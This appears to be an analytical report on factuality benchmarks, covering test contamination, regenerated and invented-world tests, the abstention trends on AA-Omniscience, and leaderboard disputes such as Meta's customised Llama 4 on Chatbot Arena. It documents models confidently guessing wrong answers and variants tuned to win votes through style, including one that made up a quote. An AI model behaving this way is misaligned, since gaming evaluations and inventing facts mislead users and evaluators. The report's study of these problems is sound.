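Testing a commercial model on private questions exposes them to its developer, so an organiser who relies on secrecy will eventually need new ones. Some organisers change their benchmark's questions regularly. In mathematics or programming, they can collect problems published after a model's training data ended, because a capable model should solve problems it has never seen.

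A model cannot recall who won an election held after its training data ended, so questions about new facts cannot test its factual memory. They can only test whether the model finds the answer by searching, reads it in a text, or declines to guess. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses such questions to study when models search. Half of its 400 questions depend on news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, months after the tested models' training data ended.

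*DeepFact* (2026) describes two early tests that also followed the news: RealTimeQA, which asked about each week's events, and FreshQA, whose creators promised regular updates to its questions about fast-changing facts. Such tests take constant work. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RealTimeQA's owners had almost stopped updating it by 2025.

Later designs need less upkeep or do not use the news. Their creators correct an existing test, write new questions about old facts, supply a text with each new fact, or invent the facts.

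### Correcting SimpleQA

SimpleQA Verified, which Haas and colleagues at Google released in September 2025, keeps 1,000 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The table shows how many questions were left after each filtering step and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score on them.

| Step | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
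| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources or several answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that three older models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

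The original set was repetitive. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that had learned one list of dates could gain up to 2.7 points. About a third of the answers were dates.

Only 145 of the 3,326 discarded questions were removed because their sources conflicted or they had more than one answer. Those 145 were 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, well above the 3% that SimpleQA's creators had estimated to be faulty. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because earlier filtering had probably concentrated the faulty questions in the smaller set. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed, and a good model will usually be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong.

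The grading of numbers had been too strict. For a question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the reference answer is 2,111,578, and under the old instructions the judge failed a response of 2,111,532. The new reference accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Ranges like this raised Gemini's F1 by 1.9 points with no change in the questions. The team also changed how the judge treats hedging, so a response that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

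Cleaning made the test easier, but favoring hard questions made it harder, and the two effects almost cancelled out across 13 models. Four models had statistically significant changes in score: o4-mini gained 2.9 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.5, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4.

Question selection probably lowered the three models' scores, so those losses don't necessarily mean that the models had overfitted to the old test. GPT-4o was one of the models used to pick hard questions, and the two Claude models are close relatives of another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of the third model used for selection, lost only 1.4 points, which is within chance.

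The smaller test is also less precise. For a model that gets about 55% of the questions right, the margin of error is 3.1 points on 1,000 questions, compared with 1.5 on the original set.

The revision does not address leaks, because Haas and colleagues published the new set too, and a leaked copy of the old SimpleQA contains nearly the same questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, is contaminated on this dataset (*SimpleQA Verified* page, 2026). Public tests may also be becoming more exposed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within about a month in late 2026, and that it now affects base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

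### New questions about old facts

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, generate a new closed-book test for every evaluation. Its short-answer part works as follows:

1. Sort 44,754 Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in a network of links. Centrality serves as a rough measure of how often the topic appears in training data.
2. Pick 500 pages from each group and a random section of each page.
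3. Have a language model write a question that the section answers, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?"
4. Have the model answer the question from the section, in a separate step. If the section doesn't contain the answer, write another question.

Each generated test has 5,000 questions with the same spread of difficulty. The pages date from September 2023, so most models could have been trained on the facts, but the questions are new.

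Bang and colleagues tested each of 13 models on three generated question sets. The standard deviation of a model's share of correct answers across the three sets averaged 0.56 percentage points. For models this accurate, random samples of 5,000 questions would give a standard deviation of about 0.6 points by chance. Regenerating the questions therefore added no visible noise beyond that of drawing a new sample.

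They also report that the models kept their relative rankings. This is easy to believe where the gaps are large, as between GPT-4o (52.6% correct) and Llama 3.3 70B (39.8%). Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B were only 0.4 points apart, so another set of questions could easily reverse their order.

A leaked copy of one test helps little with the next, but the source pages and the code are public. A developer could use them to generate a very large number of questions from the same 44,754 pages and train a model on them. The model's score would then overstate its wider knowledge.

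*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) gives an idea of how much a public generator can raise scores, although its benchmark doesn't test factuality. The training data for its models included 28,442 questions made by the same code as 599 of the test questions, with different random seeds. Removing those training questions lowered one model's score by 1.8. The effect is modest, and part of it may have been real skill.

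### New facts with the text supplied

AntiLeakBench uses questions about facts that changed recently and gives the model an article containing the answer, so it tests reading comprehension rather than recall.

The questions come from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as short statements, many with start and end dates. Software looks for a statement that changed after a chosen date. In July 2023, for example, the footballer Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The software then finds a version of Messi's Wikipedia article written after the move, checks that its summary names both the player and the new team, and fills in a template to produce the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" No one has to write or update the questions by hand. Wikidata and similar databases suit this kind of automation, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) lists other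 benchmarks that generate questions from them.

In the multiple-choice version, the options are the correct answer, the outdated one, an unrelated one and "Unknown". Wu and colleagues compared how models answered questions about changes before and after their training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Most models did worse on the later changes. Mistral Nemo's rate of choosing the correct option fell from 91.0% in an earlier period to 85.5% in a later one, and its rate of choosing the outdated option rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

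Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. However, the models can't have trained on the test questions, because the team built the questions from a copy of Wikidata dated August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models could have learned the facts themselves, which is an unfair advantage on a reading test but doesn't mean the questions leaked.

The outdated answers suggest that scores also fell because the articles contradicted what the models had learned. A model's memory can agree with an article about a change before the cutoff, but it conflicts with one about a later change, as when the model learned that Messi plays in Paris and the article places him in Miami. If a model had only lost the help of its memory, its extra errors should be spread across the wrong options. Mistral Nemo's outdated answers instead rose by 6.9 points, more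 than its correct answers fell. So the later questions probably measure how well a model sets aside what it has learned, as well as how well it reads. That ability is useful, but testing it makes the later score a poor baseline for measuring how much the earlier one was inflated.

The test also has only 819 single-fact questions for the five periods from May 2023 to August 2024. If they were spread evenly, each period would have about 164, and a difference of up to 7 points in one model's accuracy could be due to chance. Accuracy fell for many models, which is better evidence than a drop in one, but they all answered the same questions, so a harder batch would have lowered all their scores. Some models' accuracy started to fall before their own cutoffs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of text about recent events in the training data, but harder questions would have the same effect.

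### How fragile date comparisons are

Comparing scores before and after a cutoff is a common contamination check on other benchmarks too. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the result can depend on the wording of the questions.

Researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. A model can't benefit from papers it has never seen, so the later problems were presumably a little easier. Comparing scores from before and after a cutoff can therefore be off by about 2 points for reasons unrelated to training.

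The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts. In one set of papers, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those published after their cutoffs. In another set, three other models lost only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also report that a drop disappeared when a language model rewrote questions based on Wikipedia, in the style of FreshQA, without changing their answers.

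This is probably because a model can fill a blank in a familiar sentence from its memory of the text, while that memory helps much less with a rewritten question. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff is then evidence that the model remembers the source, which may be an ordinary public document rather than a leaked test. The model may have seen the source even if there is no drop.

### Invented worlds

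A benchmark's creator can also invent the facts, as researchers do when they study leaks. In RIKER, a benchmark by Roig of Kamiwaza AI, the answers exist before the documents. Software fills a database with imaginary people, properties and companies, along with the relationships between them, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three, so a question can require facts from several documents.

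The model gets the documents and answers questions such as how much the monthly rent is or how many leases a landlord has. The software compares each response with the database, and no language model writes the documents or grades the answers.

An invented world also makes it easy to test whether a model admits ignorance. If a question names a person who isn't in the database, any specific answer is false. HalluLens has a similar task with invented names, but it requires web searches to check that the names don't belong to anything real. In Roig's larger test of this kind, GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% of the answerable questions correctly and made up answers to 2.1% of the unanswerable ones. DeepSeek V3.1 scored nearly as high on the answerable questions, at 95.1%, but made up answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable ones.

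To check stability, Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings and 301 questions each, and ran four models on all of them. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Model | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.1% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 82.9% | 1.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 84.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 80.7% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 2.5 |
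| Granite-4-Small | 39.9% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 34.9% | 6.1 |

GLM-4.5 came first on two sets and DeepSeek on the other two, so the test can't show which is better, but both are clearly distinguishable from Granite. For the two best models, a spread of about 4 points would be normal for random sets of this size. Keeping the same mix of question types in every set probably reduced the spread, though four sets are too few to be sure.

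The rate of made-up answers was less stable for some models. When Roig asked four different sets of questions about the same documents, the rate for one version of Qwen3-235B ranged from 11.2% to 18.5%, so one set is not enough to rank models with similar rates.

RIKER can't measure what a model knows about the real world. Roig argues that a system that can't find known facts in artificial leases will fail on real ones, but that passing guarantees little. Roig also acknowledges that a generator whose documents vary too little offers "little to no protection against contamination".

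### Do regenerated tests give lower scores?

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues review, models generally score lower on new versions of reasoning test questions than on the originals. There is less evidence on factuality, and the most relevant comparison from 2026 is about rankings.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated a new hallucination test from Wikipedia and compared its ranking of models with those of fixed tests. The Kendall correlation was 0.695 with SimpleQA and 0.289 with TruthfulQA. Ignoring ties, the new test put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order as SimpleQA did, and about 64% in the same order as TruthfulQA did, compared with 50% expected by chance.

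The agreement with SimpleQA suggests that leaks have not badly distorted its ranking, but it doesn't rule out inflated scores shared by all the models. A test of popular misconceptions and a test drawn from encyclopedia pages measure different things, so the weak agreement with TruthfulQA isn't evidence of a leak. Deniz and colleagues warn that disagreement between a fixed and a regenerated test doesn't show whether the models or the questions caused it.

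Score levels are even harder to interpret, because they depend on how each test selects its questions. GPT-4o had an F1 of about 38 on SimpleQA, a fixed test, but got 52.6% of the HalluLens questions right. The two figures are roughly comparable because it rarely declined to answer on either test. The gap doesn't show that SimpleQA scores are deflated, since SimpleQA is hard by design, while HalluLens draws equally from well-known and obscure pages. SSP-Bench gives priority to questions that some models get right and others get wrong, so its score level is also set by design.

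Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can isolate the effect of leaks only if the questions match in difficulty. As with public and private questions, models whose training ended before the fixed test came out can serve as a baseline. *AraDynFact* (2026) compares a generated test with fixed ones in Arabic, but the tests were built separately and may differ in difficulty.

### Comparing scores from different versions

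Scores from before and after any change to a test are not directly comparable. For instance, when Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from AA-Omniscience, scores fell although the models had not changed.

Even a new prompt can make new scores incomparable with old ones. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to SimpleQA Verified, telling models that they should give their best guess and that wrong answers carry no penalty. The share of questions that models declined to answer fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The 1,000 questions were the same, but Epoch AI retired all the scores it had measured without the instruction.

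The simplest remedy is to run the old models on the new version. This becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model, so an organiser who wants a long record should also keep some anchor questions, which appear unchanged in both versions. Suppose an old model scored 60% on the old version and 60% on its anchors. A newer model scores 63% on the new version and 68% on the same anchors. The newer model's score is 8 points higher on the anchors but only 3 points higher overall, so the rest of the new version must be harder.

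Measuring a gain precisely takes many anchors. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of them, the gain measured on 300 anchors has a margin of error of about 5 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 1,900 anchors. Anchors also have to stay private, because if they leak, newer models will score too high on them, and the organiser will wrongly conclude that the models have improved and the new questions are harder.

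SimpleQA Verified takes all its questions from SimpleQA, so they can serve as rough anchors between the two tests. Anyone who kept a model's original answers can regrade those for the 1,000 remaining questions against the corrected references, as long as the prompt was the same. HalluLens and RIKER have no questions shared between versions, so their scores are comparable only while the source material, settings and grading stay the same. Bang and colleagues suggest that developers choose whichever edition of Wikipedia suits their training data. This is sensible for testing one model during development, but developers who choose different editions will be giving their models different tests.

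### Errors, repetition and favouritism

Automatic generation produces some faulty questions. People who checked 250 of the HalluLens answers accepted 97.2% of them, and a similar check of AntiLeakBench's single-fact questions found 96.7% of the answers accurate. These rates are close to the estimate for the human-written SimpleQA. An error rate of 3% hardly matters when the best model scores 53%, but it will hide real differences between models once they approach 97%. Regenerating the test doesn't help, because the same process will make new mistakes at about the same rate.

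Generated questions can also be repetitive. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had several language models write 420 questions. Eleven questions appeared word for word in the output of two or more models, and another 36 groups each contained paraphrases of a single task with the same answer. Repetition gives some topics extra weight and makes a test less precise than its size suggests. A set of 5,000 questions in which each appears twice is no more informative than a set of 2,500 distinct questions. Human writers can also repeat themselves, as SimpleQA's questions about Colombian municipalities show.

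A model that writes the questions may also have an advantage when it takes the test. For the HalluLens task with invented names, Bang and colleagues tried using one model at a time to invent the names. Mistral Nemo treated names as real least often when it had invented them itself, though it still did so for 74.6% of them. They now have two models propose names and a third combine them, with each model from a different company. When they replaced GPT-4o, one of these three, with Claude 3 Sonnet, the ranking of the three tested models stayed the same, which is reassuring, but three models are a small sample.

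In the short-answer part of HalluLens, Llama 3.1 70B writes the reference answers and judges the responses. It is also one of the 13 models tested, along with three other Llama models. Checking answers against a Wikipedia section limits the possible bias, but Bang and colleagues didn't measure how much remains. *OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese test with a similar overlap, which includes weekly news questions. Claude 3.7 merges several models' responses into the reference answers for the open-ended questions, and a Claude 3.7 model is also among the judges.

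SSP-Bench reduces the problem by using separate groups of models to guide the questions' difficulty, select the final set and take the test. RIKER avoids it with templates and an answer key, but this works only for questions whose answers software can check.

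## Guessing and abstaining in released models

If accuracy scoring leads developers to build models that guess, a prominent test that penalises errors should lead them to build models that abstain. AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues launched in November 2025, is such a test. By March 2026, its leaderboard had scores for more than 200 model versions, enough to see whether later models guess less.

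### Scores from November 2025 to December 2026

Only 3 of the 36 models at launch had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Grok 4 about 39. Claude 4.1 Opus had lower accuracy, 36%, but came first because it gave only about 31 wrong answers per 100.

The models guessed this much even though the prompt discouraged it. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to be clear when it doesn't know an answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't mention a numerical penalty. A model's score depends partly on how well it follows the instruction to admit not knowing, and people who leave it out of their own prompts may see more guessing.

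| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
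| December 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |

The March row leaves out two older Claude Opus models listed at 0%, apparently because their data was missing.

Developers also gained a stronger reason to care about the test when Artificial Analysis added it to the Intelligence Index, its headline ranking of general ability. The test was not in the index at launch, but by March 2026 it was one of the ten tests included. Artificial Analysis kept the revised version of the test in the index as one of nine tests.

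### More knowledge or more abstention

A net score can rise because a model gives more right answers or fewer wrong ones. The next table uses accuracy and the hallucination rate to calculate the number of each per 100 questions. The data come from the leaderboards that Jackson and colleagues published in March and April, the launch figures for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the later figures for Claude Fable. "Neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers.

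| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29 | 64 | 7 | −35 |
| GLM-5 | 27 | 25 | 48 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 49 | 11 | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 32 | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 45 | 11 | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 33 | 21 | 14 |
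| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 |

Google's improvement in early 2026 came from abstaining more often. Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead soon after the test's launch, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro then doubled the net score while getting slightly fewer questions right. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld the same number of extra answers at random, it would have lost about 11 correct answers per 100, but the newer model lost less than one. That is surprisingly few, given that about a third of the answers Gemini 3 Pro withheld on SimpleQA in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues were right. The new model probably also knew more, which would have offset some of the correct answers it lost by abstaining.

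GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z AI, changed even more. Per 100 questions, it gave 39 fewer wrong answers than GLM-4.7 and about 2 fewer correct ones. Random abstention at the same rate would have cut GLM-4.7's accuracy from 29% to 16%.

Accuracy fell more with Xiaomi's February 2026 update of MiMo-V2-Flash. Wrong answers dropped from 68 to 39 per 100, but correct answers also dropped, from 25 to 20. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the update on this test.

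The low hallucination rate of xAI's Grok 4.20 also came with lower accuracy. The model was not in the top three in April, so its net score was at most 20. With a hallucination rate of 17%, its accuracy was at most about 32%, compared with 41% for Grok 4. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard in December, but by the same calculation its accuracy was at most about 66%.

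OpenAI's models moved towards abstention and then back. GPT-5.1 left almost three times as many questions without a full answer as GPT-5 did, but GPT-5.2 returned to GPT-5's level and GPT-5.5 went below it. Models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, show a similar reversal. M2 gave 69 wrong answers per 100, M2.1 gave 53 and M2.5 gave 66.

Part of OpenAI's reversal may come from reasoning effort, since GPT-5.1 ran at the high setting and GPT-5.2 at the one above it. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 38 questions right and 38 wrong. The highest effort added about 6 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, so longer reasoning led it to answer more questions without improving its net score. But even at medium effort, GPT-5.2 gave about 6 more wrong answers than GPT-5.1, with almost the same accuracy.

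Anthropic's leading models improved mainly by getting more answers right. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, correct answers rose by 31 per 100 questions and wrong ones fell by about 7. Unanswered questions fell from 33 to 9 per 100, so the newer model attempted about 24 more. Even if all the extra attempts had been right, they wouldn't account for all 31 additional correct answers. But the newer model was less likely to abstain when it didn't answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer in about 73% of those cases, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

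When a model can answer most questions correctly, the rest may also be harder to recognise as unknown because it has partial information about them, whereas a model with little information can decline whole subjects. A higher hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic trained its models to guess.

### Small models trained to abstain

Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, has described training a model to abstain. One of its earlier models, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, had a net score of −83. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* criticised the model for this score and noted that the company recommended against using it for tasks that depend on knowledge.

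In May 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* introduced a larger model trained with an extra stage of reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination. The reward used "avg@k", which normally means the average score over k attempts at a question. A model that rarely answers a question correctly over many attempts probably lacks the knowledge to answer it and should abstain. The stated aim was to reinforce abstention on such questions while preserving the model's existing knowledge.

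The company reported that net score rose from −78.4 for the previous version to −24.7, which is still below the zero a model would get by refusing every question. Accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from a fall in wrong answers from 86 to 33 per 100 questions. The newer model abstained selectively, as the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from about 8% to 21%. But the extra training stage may not explain all of the change, because the newer model also had about three times as much pretraining data and reasoned before answering.

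Liquid AI probably ran the test itself, since it reports a hallucination rate of 75.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while the March leaderboard lists 94% or 87%, depending on reasoning effort. If so, it had only the 600 public questions, and its results can't show whether the improvement carries over to the private ones.

Liquid AI continued to feature AA-Omniscience in August, when *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* put the test at the top of its results table. The company's new model scored −29.5, and four larger rivals scored between −49 and −74. This is consistent with Liquid AI treating the test as a target, although the company says it did the training because small models can store fewer facts and so hallucinate more.

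Liquid AI released LFM3-1.7B in October. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a text model that fits in about 1 gigabyte of memory. In December the model had the third-lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 8%, after two Gemini 4 models. Artificial Analysis includes private questions in its tests, so this result is better evidence than Liquid AI's own figures that the habit of abstaining extends to questions the developer hadn't seen. But the questions still share a format and a prompt, and Moon found that small models' abstention can depend heavily on familiar wording.

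A model can have a low hallucination rate and still be a poor source of facts. LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%. If it also gets 8% of the questions right, as the company's May model roughly did, it would get about 7 in every 100 wrong and give no full answer to the other 85. Its net score would be about 1, and around half of its attempted answers would be wrong. MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1% in September. A model with that rate could get every attempt wrong and still have a net score of −1.

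Such scores would have looked impressive at launch, when a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. By March 2026, at least 16 entries scored above zero, some of them the same model at different settings, so refusing every question would no longer have placed a model near the top.

Net scores can also rank a model that answers almost no questions correctly above one that answers far more correctly. In March, Google's Gemma 3 270M answered 0.9% of the questions correctly and scored −31. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max Thinking answered 30% correctly but scored −34, because it gave twice as many wrong answers. Gemma's abstentions may not reflect uncertainty at all, since the judge's instructions also count an empty response as not attempted.

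Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty for a wrong answer in a future version. With that change, Qwen would score about −2 and Gemma about −15. GPT-5 would overtake GLM-5, 16 points to 14. Neither penalty is objectively right, but a user who can easily check answers may prefer the smaller one.

A small model that abstains can still be useful because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, it can pass a question to a search engine or another tool when it can't answer. Buyers who plan to use a model this way need to know whether it declines the right questions.

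### Abstention on other tests

On the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than the more cautious GPT-5, with about one more correct answer per 100 questions. But o3 gave about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 31 for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues also report attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions that a model answered correctly, on which GPT-5 led by 64.3% to 58.2%.

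These results also help show whether a model abstains across tests or only on one. For each model, the table compares the share of AA-Omniscience questions that got neither a correct nor a wrong answer at the highest reasoning setting listed in March with the share of FACTS questions that the model declined.

| Model | AA-Omniscience | FACTS closed-book | FACTS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
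| o3 | 7.9% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | 10.6% | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.0% | 5.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.4% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.9% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 35.6% | 31.3% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.5% | 45.1% | 22.6% |

A model that is cautious on one test tends to be cautious on the others. The rank correlation in caution between AA-Omniscience and the closed-book test is about 0.85 across the 14 models that appear in both sets of results. The correlation between the closed-book test and the search test, in which models answer with a search engine, is about 0.79 across 15 models.

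There are large exceptions, though. GPT-5.1 was one of the more cautious models on AA-Omniscience but declined only 11% of the FACTS closed-book questions, fewer than GPT-5. Different reasoning settings could explain this, since only about 7% of GPT-5.1's AA-Omniscience responses were neither correct nor wrong when it ran without reasoning. The instruction to admit ignorance could also affect some models more than others. Someone who chooses GPT-5.1 for its high net score could therefore find that it guesses more in a product with different settings.

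All these models came out before AA-Omniscience or within weeks of its launch, so developers had little or no time to train for it. The correlations show that the habit was general then, but not whether the later improvements in Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 or Liquid AI's models carry over to tests those developers had less reason to target.

### Whether the test changed training

The most suggestive evidence is the timing. By April 2026, Google, Z AI, Xiaomi and xAI had all released models that guessed much less than earlier ones but had flat or lower accuracy on this test. Ordinary gains in knowledge would not produce that pattern.

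But developers had other reasons to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues had published the first version of their argument against accuracy scoring in September 2025, and customers complain about invented facts whether or not a leaderboard counts them. Some developers had also made cautious models before AA-Omniscience existed. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini, the two models most reluctant to answer in the FACTS results, both came out before November 2025, and the trade OpenAI made between o3 and GPT-5 is also older than the test.

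There is no comparison group of developers who couldn't see the test, and each new model differs from the last in its data, size and training methods as well as in how often it abstains. Liquid AI's account makes a direct influence more plausible, but Liquid AI is one small company and doesn't say that the benchmark prompted the training.

Small differences between dates are also unreliable. GPT-5's accuracy was 39% at launch and 41% in March, and Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16, although the models had the same names. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Jackson and colleagues found a standard deviation of apparently less than half a point in tests of ten repeated runs. The questions, the grading or the models may have changed. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a hallucination rate 38 points lower than Gemini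 3 Pro's, while the difference in the March figures is 41 points. Shifts of this size don't undermine the main findings for Gemini or GLM, but they could account for a lead of 2 or 3 points.

The question set changed in October, so scores from before and after are harder to compare. Claude Fable 5.2's net score in December was 24 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1's in September. Easier questions probably don't explain the increase, since most models scored lower on the new set, but the exact gain is uncertain without both models' scores on the same questions.

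Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the private half of the FACTS closed-book test, with no instruction to abstain, would directly test why it improved on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4% of the FACTS closed-book questions. If Gemini 3.1 Pro declined many more and gave far fewer wrong answers, Google would have changed the model's general behaviour. If it still answered almost everything, the improvement would depend on AA-Omniscience's prompt or questions.

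## Leaderboard disputes and who controls the hidden questions

Private questions protect a test only if the people who control them are careful and have no stake in the result. The best-documented disputes over this control concern Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and FrontierMath, a mathematics test. There seems to be no comparable, well-documented dispute over a factuality test. This is only weak evidence that factuality tests have avoided the problem, because in both disputes most outsiders learned of the arrangements only after they were in place.

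### Meta's special version of Llama 4

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

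In April 2025 users questioned the ranking of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick. The version on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one Meta had released for download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena blamed Meta for not making clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its rules.

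Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the matter, gives an example of the customised model's style. Asked what time it was, the model replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. In another example, voters preferred an answer about *The Wizard of Oz* that made up something Dorothy says. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had a clear winner, voters would have done no better than chance, so the company may have looked at unusually close contests or applied its own taste.

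Even if that figure is too high, voters clearly reward style as well as truth. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer. The Llama 4 case is therefore evidence that a company can tune a model to a popularity ranking, but not that anyone has gamed a factuality test.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

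Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones.

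Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. A company could enter several unnamed variants of a model, look at their scores and release only the best. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. No academic laboratory had any private variants.

To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

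LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that gets two noisy scores and publishes the higher one benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated picking the best of several variants. They report a gain of about 100 points with 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points with 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

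Much of this disagreement is about whether to count only gains from luck or also gains from finding a better variant. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to that, which suggests that it counted only luck. The simulation also let the variants differ in their true scores. LMArena regards finding the better variant as a legitimate use of the site, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". That is reasonable if voters prefer more useful or more accurate models, but if they prefer models that use more emojis, the company has only found the variant that does best on the leaderboard.

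LMArena also argues that luck's effect on a model's score disappears as people vote on the released model. The effect does fade, but slowly. If old and new votes count equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones still leaves 60% of the original effect. New votes also can't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' taste.

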